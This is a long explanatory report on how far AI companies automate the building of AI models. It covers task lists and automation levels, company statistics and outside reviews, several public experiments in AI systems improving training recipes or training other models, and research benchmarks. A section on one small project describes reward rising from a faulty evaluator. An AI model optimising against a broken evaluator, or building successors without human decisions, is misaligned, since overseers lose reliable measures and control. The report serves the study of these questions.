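# Benchmarks and industrial reports as evidence on how far AI training pipelines are automated

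## How AI models are built and what it means to automate the work

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of the work of building new AI models. That work, called the training pipeline, runs from choosing research ideas through training to the decision to release a finished model. Companies already use AI for much of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, Anthropic's own model, had written more than 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026.

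In 1964 the early computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that the first machine more intelligent than people would set off an "intelligence explosion", with machines designing ever better machines. People disagree about whether today's use of AI in research is the start of anything like that. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2025 workshop that brought together AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Among the participants with strong views, some expected rapid progress towards very high degrees of automation, while others expected slower progress and an early plateau. The two groups also make different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not settle their disagreement. Outsiders have little data, and interpreting it requires knowing what AI research involves.

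### One model, from idea to release

Suppose a company wants its next model to handle long programming jobs better than the current one. Researchers start by proposing changes, such as a new source of training data, a different model architecture or a different way of rewarding good answers. At this stage people read, argue and form hypotheses, then decide which few proposals get staff and computing power. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers on behalf of the research organisation Epoch AI. He found that high-level planning takes up relatively little of their time but is crucial to a project's productivity, and he classed it among the harder parts to automate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites some evidence the other way, from an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas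 would score better on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), in some cases more accurately than human experts. However, picking the better of two supplied ideas is a narrower job than deciding what to work on.

The next step is to prepare the data. A language model learns from enormous quantities of text, which the company has to collect, clean and, increasingly, generate. AI models already do much of the sorting. Toner and colleagues describe how companies now filter training data at massive scale with a technique called "LLM-as-a-judge", in which a language model grades material that people would once have graded. Someone still has to decide what the filter should count as good. For the programming model, that might mean choosing between a small set of carefully reviewed code and a much larger set of mixed quality.

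Researchers test the proposals on small models before spending heavily. They write and debug the code, run the experiments and analyze the results to judge whether an apparent gain is real and likely to hold at full size. Owen's interviewees expected coding and debugging to be automated first. Owen grouped the analysis of results with high-level planning as harder to automate, because it takes careful reasoning about unfamiliar situations and mistakes have serious consequences.

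The changes that survive go into pre-training, the large run in which many processors adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts text well. Engineers spread the computation across machines, watch for faults and restart the run after a failure. Somebody has to decide how much of the company's computing power to commit and, when something looks wrong, whether to continue, go back to an earlier saved copy or stop. Chan and colleagues note that watching a large run is tricky and involves many rules of thumb and improvised interventions, and that data on how well AI helps with it remain limited.

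A model that has only been pre-trained can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions or finish a job. Post-training addresses this partly through worked examples and partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards successes. For the programming model, staff would need many practice tasks, each with its own scoring, known as environments. One company employee at the workshop described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand of them, far more than he could have made alone. The main decisions at this stage are what to reward and whether a recipe that worked on a small scale justifies a large run.

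Evaluation comes next, although staff test the model throughout development. They design and run tests of skill and safety, read the model's answers, and judge whether the scores mean what they seem to mean and whether the model is good enough and safe enough to release. Release requires engineering work to keep the service running under load, and a decision about who gets the model, when, and with what safeguards. Companies often make an earlier, less visible decision to let their own researchers use the model, which can then help build its successor. According to Toner and colleagues, researchers frequently start working with a new model before the public can.

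### Dividing the work into tasks

Measuring how much of this work AI does requires a list of the tasks involved. Economists who study automation usually use O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in about 1,000 occupations. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) explains why the database is little use here. The closest occupation to a researcher at a leading AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and its first task is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". That describes nearly everything an AI engineer does, so a rating of how far AI has automated the task would cover both choosing a research direction and repairing a crashed script. The descriptions are this broad because the database had to cover the whole US economy and dates from before large language models.

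Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho therefore drew up a list of tasks for AI research alone. They published it in June 2026 in Epoch AI's newsletter for its staff's more informal and opinionated pieces, and the views are theirs, not necessarily the organisation's. Using earlier literature and their own brainstorming, they listed over sixty tasks in six categories. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a glossary entry on the project, gives the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

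Each category is divided into subcategories, and each subcategory into tasks. "Run", for instance, has three subcategories: monitoring training and evaluation runs, maintaining large clusters of processors, and keeping the public service stable. The authors split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. They divided tasks that call for "taste" especially finely, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe, because people disagree most about those. They considered arranging the list by stage of model development but decided against it, because some tasks, such as writing experiment code, occur at several stages and others don't fit neatly into any.

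Every task on the list has an automation level from 0 to 5. The labels in the table are Epoch AI's, and the descriptions follow its wording closely.

| Level | Label | What AI does and what people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing. |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally convenient for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing a write-up. It changes neither how the work gets done nor who does it. |
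| 2 | Assists | AI meaningfully speeds up or improves parts of the task. A person mostly drives, and reviews everything. |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close human direction. A person still makes the calls and stitches the pieces together. |
| 4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task end to end from a high-level request. A person supervises, corrects the course and approves the output. |
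| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the task end to end, with little or no human involvement. |

The monitoring of a training run makes a convenient illustration. At level 2 an engineer watches the charts herself, and when an error appears she gives the log to an AI model, which suggests likely causes. She checks the suggestion and writes the fix. At level 3 she tells the AI system which machines to examine; it works through the logs, finds the failing processor and drafts a repair, while she decides whether to pause the run and puts the repair in place. At level 4 she asks it to keep the run healthy overnight. It does the watching, the diagnosis and most of the repair, and she looks in, corrects it where necessary and approves the restart. At level 5 the system notices a problem that nobody has pointed out, works out what to do, tests a solution and applies it, and the engineer perhaps reads about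 it the next morning. (The level-5 case follows the description that Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives in its report on Anthropic's use of the scale.)

The technical work at levels 4 and 5 may be exactly the same. In this example, the difference is whether the engineer has to approve the restart. A company could drop that requirement without any improvement in the model, or keep it long after the model was good enough to work without it.

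Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and invites corrections. More fundamentally, a list of what human researchers do may include tasks that automated research would drop. For example, AI systems that can pass information to one another directly might never need to write a memo of key takeaways. Epoch AI also concedes that future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like present-day research, which the list would miss.

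### Capability, use and speed

Claims about automation tend to conflate three questions: whether AI could do a task (capability), whether it does the task inside the company (use), and whether that makes progress faster (speed).

Capability is the easiest to test from outside, because anyone with access to a model can set it a task and score the result. But Chan and colleagues observe that current benchmarks mainly test software engineering and have much less on other work, such as generating research ideas and choosing among them. Epoch AI's newsletter makes a similar complaint about a well-known measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The measure tracks the length of tasks an AI system can complete, based on how long they take a skilled human. The newsletter argues that coordinating five projects with no clear criterion of success is different from fine-tuning a small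 model.

A company may not use AI for a task even when the AI is capable of it. Owen's interviewees mentioned that researchers may need to know their own code intimately, and would lose that knowledge if they handed the code over to AI. They also mentioned that AI agents running their own experiments may need a lot of computing power. A company may also limit an AI's permissions for security reasons. Only the company can see most of this, so evidence on use comes mainly from its own records.

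The automation scale can be applied to either question, so the two are easy to confuse. Denain, Kwon and Ho, as outsiders, estimated how far current AI systems automate each task in general. Anthropic applied the same scale to its own work, Mint reports, by examining internal records such as Slack messages. A "4" on the original list therefore does not mean quite the same thing as a "4" at Anthropic.

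Speed is the hardest to establish, partly because of a rule from computer engineering called Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If coding makes up half of a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project takes 0.55 of its former time, a speed-up of about 1.8. Even instantaneous coding would only double the project's speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an example of this at Anthropic, where human review of code became the constraint as Claude produced more of it. Owen adds that computing power may run short and that extra output on today's important tasks may bring diminishing returns, and says it is unclear how automating tasks would translate into faster progress on whole projects.

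Published figures show the gap between code output and the pace of AI progress. According to Anthropic, its engineers in mid-2026 were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average in 2021–2025. METR examined the company that autumn. Its main finding, in the words of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), was that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year before. The two figures cover different periods and measure different things, so their ratio is not meaningful, but the eightfold rise in code was far from an eightfold rise in the pace of progress. The doubling alone also does not show how much of the speedup came from AI rather than from more staff or computing power.

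AI research can accelerate substantially before it is fully automated. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked this possibility. By Amdahl's law, tripling the speed of nine-tenths of the work makes the whole 2.5 times as fast, even if people are still in charge of every task.

### Why high levels do not make a closed loop

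A closed learning loop is a cycle in which a model improves its successor's weights and the successor then takes over the developer's role. No step in the cycle needs a human decision.

A company could reach high automation levels without having any such loop. At level 4, a person approves the output, so a company that rated 4 on every one of its sixty-odd tasks would have AI doing most of the work and a human decision in each task. Level 5 allows "little" human involvement as well as none, and even a little may keep the loop open if it consists of choosing what to train next. If fifty-nine of sixty tasks were at level 5 and the choice of research direction were at level 3, the average would be 4.97, but the loop would still be open. The scale also doesn't measure whether a newly trained model goes on to train the next one. An older model could do all the work of training a newer one, with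 the highest rating on every task, and the newer one might go straight to customers without ever training anything.

Mint reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, Claude worked at level 3 or 4 in more than 90% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, and at level 4 in 26%. Anthropic found level 5 in none of the work it measured. The company uses the term recursive self-improvement for the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. In June it wrote of that point, "We are not there yet".

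### The kinds of public evidence

Almost everything the public knows about automation inside AI companies comes from what Toner and colleagues call "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". In September 2026 Anthropic said it would embed outside evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would check figures like those in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which cover AI's share of the research, the oversight of AI agents and the division of computing power.

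Even when a company gives an outside reviewer access to its data, the public may not see most of the key evidence. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive internal data and could freely publish its highest-level conclusions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR notes that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings. A company and its reviewer can also disagree about a published risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts the company's finding that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

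Chan and colleagues want to supplement the existing measures with less familiar ones, such as how researchers divide their time and how a company's research spending splits between capital and labour. They argue for using several measures together because none tracks automation perfectly. For now, most of the evidence comes in the following forms.

| Kind of evidence | Who produces it | Question it addresses |
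|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | University groups, evaluation organisations such as METR, AI companies | Capability, under test conditions |
| Technical reports on new models | The company that built the model | Capability; also use, where the report describes AI's part in building the model |
| Company statistics (AI-written code, automation levels, numbers of agents) | The company, from its own records | Use; speed only by inference |
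| Staff surveys | Companies, sometimes outside researchers | Use and speed, as staff perceive them |
| Risk reports | The company, sometimes with a published outside review | All three, as steps in an argument about danger |

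## What makes a learning loop closed, tested on public experiments

Evidence from AI companies rarely shows how one model's work feeds into the next model. But researchers have built small versions of that feedback in public and described them in enough detail to tell what the AI did from what people did.

Comparing the public experiments requires a fixed standard, because definitions of "recursive self-improvement" vary widely. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that some definitions cover any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes almost every invention. Anthropic's definition covers only full automation.

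### Five conditions

The five conditions listed below are this report's own working test for a closed learning loop, not an established standard. None of the researchers discussed here set out to meet them.

1. Weights: the AI's development work changes a successor's weights.
2. Takeover: the successor takes over the developer's role.
3. No human decision: nobody has to choose, approve or repair anything inside the cycle.
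4. Independent check: an evaluator that the loop does not control confirms the gain.
5. Persistence: the gain survives more than one round.

"Development work" means what a model's developers do, such as choosing the data, writing the training code or setting the rewards. It does not include the model's own attempts at training tasks. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each updated version of the model makes the next attempts, so if these counted, almost any such run would qualify as a closed loop.

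The weights and takeover conditions have to hold for the same model. An AI system that trains a small model and then keeps working unchanged does not meet both, because the small model does not take over its work.

People inevitably build the starting point, and a loop can still be closed if they do. But if they also permanently fix the goal or the evaluator, the loop is only partial, even if nobody touches it after launch. A closed loop would need its own way to judge candidates and to set new tests once the old ones became too easy. A loop that writes its own tests could get better at those tests and nothing else, so outsiders need the independent check to tell whether the models are really improving.

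### Agents that rewrite training recipes

A training recipe is the complete program that trains a model, including the code that loads the data, defines the network's layout and updates the weights in response to errors. Ning, Li and colleagues gave AI agents three public recipes to improve (*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, May 2026).

One recipe, Parameter Golf, trains a language model that must fit into 16 megabytes and finish training in ten minutes on eight high-end chips. Its score is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. NanoChat-D12 pre-trains a small language model within a fixed time, and its score, CORE, comes from a set of language tests. The aim of CIFAR-10 Airbench96 is to train an image classifier to 96% accuracy as fast as possible.

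In each trial, an agent read the record of earlier trials, proposed a change with a reason for it, edited the code and submitted it. An evaluator outside the editable code then ran the recipe and measured the result. Each trial added a score to the shared record or, if it failed, the reason, such as a crash, a file 2,056 bytes too large or an accuracy just short of the target. Each agent had a speciality. Parameter Golf had ten specialities, including architecture, tokenization and compression, and the other two recipes had five each.

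Before launch, people chose the recipes, set up the evaluators, decided which files the agents could edit, and wrote the prompts, the background notes and the list of specialities. After launch, nobody picked which ideas to try, edited the code, changed a score or fixed a failed trial.

| Recipe | Trials | Starting score | Final score | Change | Trials that set a new best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
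| Parameter Golf | 900 | 1.0810 bits per byte | 1.0722 | 0.81% lower | 36 |
| NanoChat-D12 | 200 | 0.1618 CORE | 0.2244 | 38.7% higher | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | 97 | 26.36 seconds | 25.15 seconds | 4.59% less time | 4 |

Of the 1,197 trials, 45 improved on the best recipe so far, 592 ran properly without improving on it, and 560 broke a limit or failed in some other way.

The large gain on NanoChat-D12 came mostly from one discovery. In the seventh trial, an agent specialising in systems found that the model's attention layers (the parts that relate each word to earlier ones) were using slow code, and moved all twelve to a faster version. This left part of the time budget unused. Later agents read about the spare time in the record and used it to train on more text, which produced the biggest single jump in the score. Part of the gain on the image classifier came from removing accuracy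 checks that the recipe had been running only for its log, which saved time without improving how well the model learns.

Ning and colleagues also ran 600 control trials on Parameter Golf, 200 for each of three variations. The most telling one removed the shared record. Specialist agents without it set only 3 new bests, all in the first 75 trials, while specialists with the record had set 16 after 200 trials. A single generalist agent with the record set 14, and ten identical agents set 10, but both ended with worse scores than the specialists. So the agents were using the feedback, not just making hundreds of independent guesses and keeping the lucky ones.

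This is fully development work, and no person took part in the search. The agents could not alter the evaluator, but they optimised against the same scores that the paper reports as gains, and the NanoChat-D12 baseline is a single run. The loop is not closed because it lacks takeover. Nothing in the experiment retrained the agents, and a model that classifies small images cannot write the next training recipe. Only the code and the record of trials improved from one trial to the next. Ning and colleagues call their loop "closed" in the weaker sense that measurements feed back into later proposals. They also say that their agents combined and adapted known techniques but came up with nothing as new as the original Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

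*TrainExplorer* (2026) applies a similar method to post-training. Agents running on the language model GLM-5.2 read about published training methods, choose a strategy, and then change one component at a time to see which change made the difference. They had ten hours and one chip for each job, a fixed evaluator, and four small base models with up to four billion parameters. The models' average score across seven tests rose from 7.53 to 39.02, while the post-trained versions from the companies that made them averaged 51.14. The agents' versions beat the companies' on one test, of calling software tools, by 92 to 85. Here too, GLM-5.2 itself did not change, and none of the models it trained replaced it.

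### A model trained to do machine-learning engineering

In those two experiments the developer never changes. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), by a team from the company Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, instead trains the developer. The developer is a language model, also called Frontis-MA1, that writes programs to train other models.

The team first assembled 5,758 practice tasks, mostly from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. Each task comes with data, a description, hidden answers and a program that scores submissions. The model learns four operations: drafting a program from scratch, improving one that works, debugging one that doesn't, and combining two programs to get the strengths of both.

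Training had two stages. The first trained the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 26,259 examples of successful programs and revisions by stronger "teacher" models. In the second, the model wrote programs, an isolated computer ran and scored them, and reinforcement learning used the scores to adjust the model's weights. The method favours the best attempts over adequate ones, because an engineer with hours to spend submits only the best result.

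The team tested the model in a harness that keeps every program written so far, repeatedly selects a promising one, and prompts the model to apply one of the four operations to it. The benchmark, MLE-Bench Lite, consists of 22 past Kaggle competitions, and the model had twelve hours for each on a single consumer graphics card. In this harness, the original Qwen model earned a medal in 39.39% of attempts and Frontis-MA1 in 60.61%. Only the weights differed, so the 21-point gain must come from the training. A more elaborate harness raised Frontis-MA1's score to 71.21%, just below the 72.73% that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved in its own harness. The same training also raised a second, slightly smaller model from 34.85% to 53.03%.

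The check on the gain is reasonably good. The benchmark comes from other researchers, its answers were hidden, and the team removed overlapping competitions from the training data. Ten tasks based on published scientific papers also provide some evidence beyond Kaggle. The trained model matched the best published result on seven of them, while the original model did so on five.

The experiment has two weaknesses as a step towards a closed loop, the first being its reliance on stronger teacher models. The paper justifies the first stage of training by citing evidence that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, while a stronger teacher can introduce new ones. A company's best model has no stronger teacher, so how much of the gain would remain without one matters much more for the next frontier model than for a 35-billion-parameter model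 that is catching up.

The other is what the trained model does. In about 87% of the practice tasks, the program has to sort things into categories (classification) or predict a number (regression). In one of the test competitions, Frontis-MA1 built a program that identifies plants from their leaves. It was not training a language model or its own successor, and people designed the training that changed its weights. The paper describes the work as "meta-evolution", in which a system's past attempts go into training the model that makes future ones. It reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a sustained loop in which each upgraded system improves how its successors are made. The "1" in the name stands for generation 1, and the model has not built a second generation.

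### Loops that change only code

Two better-known systems do not change the weights of their underlying model. Google's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose changes to programs and automated tests to select which changes to keep. It can improve kernels, the low-level code that runs a model's computations on a chip. Faster kernels make the next training run cheaper, which is a kind of feedback. But *AI Trains AI*, an article on public self-improvement experiments, points out that the Gemini model that writes the proposals learns nothing from them.

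The Darwin Gödel Machine, which the Japanese company Sakana AI released in May 2025, is an AI agent that edits its own harness. It tests each edit on coding problems, and an edited version can go on to make further edits. According to a brief account in the newsletter article *The Speciation of Intelligence*, its score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, rose from 20% to 50% over successive rounds. The system is unusual in having both takeover and persistence. But its language model is frozen, so all of the improvement has to come from better use of the same model.

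### A rising reward from a broken evaluator

A much smaller project shows why the independent check has to be more than a formality. Dan Austin, a software engineer who lists Microsoft as his employer, released ai-trains-ai in July 2026. An outer agent writes complete reinforcement-learning jobs for an inner model with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Each job runs once, a hidden test scores the inner model, and the outer agent is trained on that score. The project ran about 1,750 of these jobs, according to Austin's model card, *ai-trains-ai trainer agent (LoRA adapter, step 34)*, which he published as Danau5tin.

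In an early version, the evaluator checked whether the inner model was using its tools, and this check had a weight of 0.4 in the reward. The check looked for the tool's name in the wrong place in the data, but Austin's tests missed the mistake because they used a different data format. In the real runs, the check never registered a tool call, yet the reward still went up. Austin found the fault, threw away the trained agent, redesigned the tasks and the evaluator, and started again. *AI Trains AI* describes the fault, drawing on his retrospective. The model card refers readers to the project's GitHub repository for the full write-ups, including those of the failed attempts.

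The agent hadn't cheated, and it had no control over the evaluator. Reinforcement learning raised whatever the evaluator actually measured. An outsider couldn't have told from a rising curve whether the evaluator worked, which is a good reason to want a second test that plays no part in the training. In the corrected run, Austin kept one such test, a type of task the agent never trained on. The average reward on it rose from 0.399 to 0.545 by step 34, then fell to 0.49 by step 54. Each average comes from only ten attempts, and Austin calls them noisy.

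The table compares all six experiments with the five conditions.

| Experiment | Weights | Takeover | No human decision | Independent check | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist agents (Ning and colleagues) | Yes, in small models | No | Yes, during the search | Yes, but the agents optimised against it | Not tested |
| TrainExplorer | Yes, in small models | No | Yes, during the search | Yes, a fixed benchmark | Not tested |
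| Frontis-MA1 | Partly: AI-written programs served as training data, but people designed the training | Partly: it builds other models, not its successor | No | Yes, outside benchmarks | Not tested |
| AlphaEvolve | No | No | Yes, during the search | Yes, automated tests | Not tested across models |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | No | Yes, for the harness only | Yes, during the search | Yes, coding benchmarks | Yes, for the harness only |
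| ai-trains-ai | Yes, in small models | No | No: Austin had to find a fault and restart | Partly: faulty at first, then corrected | Not tested |

None of the six systems is a closed loop. In none of them does a newly trained model take over, and none meets all the other conditions, though each of those is met by at least one system in the table. Cost probably explains much of this. To complete the cycle, an AI system has to train a model at least as good at development as itself, which is expensive if the system is already good. Austin's outer agent has 35 billion parameters, about twenty times as many as the larger of the two inner models. The lack of a public closed loop is therefore only weak evidence that companies that can afford to train large models don't have one, but it is no reason to assume that they do. The same conditions apply to technical reports on released models, such as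 iCoder-27B and those of the Chinese company MiniMax, and to a company's account of its own research.

### Why a closed loop may still fizzle out

A loop could meet all five conditions and run without human intervention, yet produce only limited gains rather than an explosion. Suppose the first round improves a model by 10 points on some scale and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on. They total 18.75 points after four rounds and never exceed 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20, however long the loop runs.

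If each round instead brings 1.1 times the gain of the last, the gains are 10, 11, 12.1 and so on. The total after ten rounds is about 159 points, and the twentieth round alone adds 61. A loop is self-sustaining if this ratio is at least 1, the level at which every round adds another 10 points. Even a steady 10 points per round becomes faster progress over time if each round is shorter than the last. Shorter rounds bring the halving series to its limit of 20 sooner, but they don't raise that limit.

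Cunningham and colleagues point out that an intelligence explosion doesn't follow from machines designing better machines if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if the loop runs short of something else it needs. I. J. Good had thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could do this.

The specialist agents' results look more like the halving series. On NanoChat-D12, CORE had reached 0.2241 by the 25th trial, and the remaining 175 trials added 0.0003. On Parameter Golf, about 89% of the improvement came in the first 200 of 900 trials. But these were the same agents working on the same small problem until there was little left to find. In a closed loop, each round would have a better developer than the last, and no public experiment has measured how much difference that makes.

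### How strong the feedback is now

In September 2026, Cunningham and eight co-authors, economists and AI researchers from METR and several universities, used published data to try to estimate how strong the feedback is. They asked whether AI is already good enough for its contribution to speed up AI progress while the number of researchers, training compute and other outside inputs stay constant. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration". It requires only that progress not depend on adding more people, so it can happen without a closed loop.

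Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, *A*. If researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the computing power, *A* has doubled. The feedback runs in a circle: higher efficiency gives more capable models, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort raises efficiency again. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. For the circle as a whole, the elasticities multiply, and progress accelerates by itself if

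(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to efficiency) > 1.

They use 1 for the return to research. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency was tripling every year, and the number of researchers and the supply of chips were each also growing about threefold a year. Effort therefore had to double for each doubling of efficiency to keep progress at a constant rate.

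They use 6.5 for the response of capability to efficiency, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks. The 6.5 figure depends on how that score has risen with training compute.

They can't estimate the response of research effort to capability directly, because studies of how much AI helps researchers don't relate the help to the model's capability. Instead, they calculate how large it would need to be. The other two factors are 1 and 6.5, so for the product of all three to exceed 1, this one has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. One more point on the index would therefore have to make research at least 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research at least that much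 more productive.

The test of whether reality comes close starts in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent. Studies from around that time had not established that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, and Claude Opus 4.8 was 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point.

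A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points to the index. If each point raised research effort by 15%, those points would double research effort, which is what the next doubling of efficiency requires. At 9% per point, effort rises by only about 48%. Multiplying the three factors gives roughly 0.56, a little over half the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. In this model, a loop below the threshold slows down gradually but has no fixed ceiling, unlike the halving series, which has a ceiling of 20 points.

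Cunningham and colleagues call this a "back-of-the-envelope calculation", and some of its figures are weak. They consider the fourfold survey result very likely too high, which would put the true value even further below the threshold. The survey also appears in the report on Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points come from a different model. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think the value has been rising, so the latest models may contribute more per point than the average.

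Their choice of growth rate matters even more. Besides the tripling they use, they list other estimates of annual efficiency growth, the highest of which is tenfold. With that rate and the same formula and other inputs, the threshold drops from 15% to about 7%, and the estimated 9% would be enough. But if AI had made researchers only twice as productive, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the value would be about 4% per point, below even the lower threshold. Research effort may also be growing faster than the threefold rate they assume. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by its own coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in effort would mean a lower return on it and a higher threshold. The evidence favours their conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but not by a wide margin.

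The model also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale of training, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found that most recent ones help more in large runs. If so, automated research could produce excellent algorithms before there is enough computing power to use them. A shortage of computing power for experiments could also slow the research itself. Leaving out money, on the other hand, makes the model underestimate the total feedback. More capable models bring in revenue, which buys chips and data for building still more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues set this loop aside because it is slower.

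Crossing the threshold would also not guarantee that the acceleration lasts. AI is likely to help with some parts of training much more than others, especially where results are easy to check, and the paper shows how this can lead to a "growth spurt" that stalls. For example, suppose a training run has two necessary processes that use equal amounts of computing power. If AI research cuts what one of them uses to almost nothing, the whole run needs about half as much computing power, and further work on that process can save almost nothing more. Some parts also have a natural limit. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast, and this kind of improvement gave the NanoChat-D12 agents their largest gain.

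## What benchmarks of AI research and engineering show

AI is likely to speed up work most when the results are easy to check, and such work is also the easiest to turn into benchmarks. In a benchmark, researchers give an AI agent a task, tools and a budget of time, money or computing power. An evaluator scores the agent's submission, and the researchers compare the score with what people have achieved.

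The full version of MLE-bench has 75 past Kaggle competitions, and each competition's leaderboard shows whether an agent's entry would have earned a medal. On the shorter version that the Frontis-MA1 team used, GPT-5.6 Sol won medals in nearly three-quarters of attempts, so it can usually do this job about as well as a successful competitor. But the competition organisers had already chosen the problem, collected the data and decided what would count as success.

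### Which stages the benchmarks cover

Most tests of AI research have a fixed target and an automatic evaluator, according to an overview in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The table lists six well-known tests.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Yardstick | Stage of the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Trains models for 75 Kaggle competitions | Human leaderboards | Experiment code |
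| RE-Bench | Solves seven research-engineering problems | Human experts under time limits | Small experiments, optimisation |
| PaperBench | Replicates published AI papers | The original papers | Implementing a known idea |
| CORE-Bench | Reproduces published studies from their code and data | The published results | Running and checking experiments |
| PostTrainBench | Post-trains small language models | The developers' own post-trained versions | Post-training, with some data preparation |
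| METR's time horizon | Completes software tasks of varying length | The time people need | Engineering at several stages |

Together, the six benchmarks cover the middle of the training pipeline fairly well. They include pre-training only at small scale, for instance in contests to speed up the training of a model the size of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. In all six, someone else has already chosen the problem the agent works on. None requires the agent to look after a run on thousands of chips, divide a company's computing power between projects, judge whether a recipe that worked on a small model is worth trying in a large run, or decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

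METR has begun to fill one gap in the benchmarks, the design of evaluations. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that call for more judgment. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Companies also have private tests, such as an OpenAI suite that the news site The Decoder describes as based on real research tasks.

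### PostTrainBench: training a small model in ten hours

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is the benchmark closest to a whole stage of the pipeline, and the one on which TrainExplorer, described above, ran its agents. It pairs four small base models with seven tests: school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming, graduate-level science, function calling (writing correct commands for software tools), creative writing and health advice. For each of the 28 pairs, an agent has ten hours and one chip to raise the model's score on the test. The agent has internet access but is given no starter code or training data. It may not train on the test's questions, change the evaluator or hand in a different model.

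In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. The agent found a public collection of programming examples, wrote a filter to remove any that overlapped with the test, and began training on about 203,000 of them. The job timed out after nearly six hours, when it was 38% complete. With four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and completed a training run. It then found the missing configuration file that had kept the model from loading, and trained again on 30,000 examples. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37.3%, and using Claude cost $4.62.

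The overall score is a weighted average, in which each test's weight is proportional to

1 / (official model's score − base model's score).

"Official" means the version that the model's own developer post-trained. With these weights, closing the whole gap between the base and official models on any one of the seven tests adds the same amount to the average. The base models average 7.5% and the official ones 51.1%, so that amount is (51.1 − 7.5) / 7, or about 6.2 points.

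In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%. Function calling accounted for about 5.5 of the 15.7 points it gained, and the science test for another 3.8. But the science test is multiple choice, and the trained models scored 25.5% on it, about what random guessing would give. The base models had scored 8.5%, below chance, because they often failed to answer in the required format. Showing the base models a few worked examples, without any training, raised their overall average to 18.1%. So a good part of the early progress came from teaching models to answer in the required format. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily in this way, and thought that going much further would take reinforcement learning, learning from stronger models, or new methods.

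Newer agents have gone further. *TrainExplorer* reports results from November 2026 for one of the base models, Qwen3-4B, which starts at 4.5%.

| Test | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Trained by Claude Opus 4.8 | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 93.5 | 47.0 | 84.0 |
| School mathematics | 75.0 | 51.5 | 82.2 |
| Programming | 56.1 | 29.0 | 70.1 |
| Graduate-level science | 30.5 | 27.7 | 33.3 |
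| Health advice | 27.5 | 32.6 | 29.6 |
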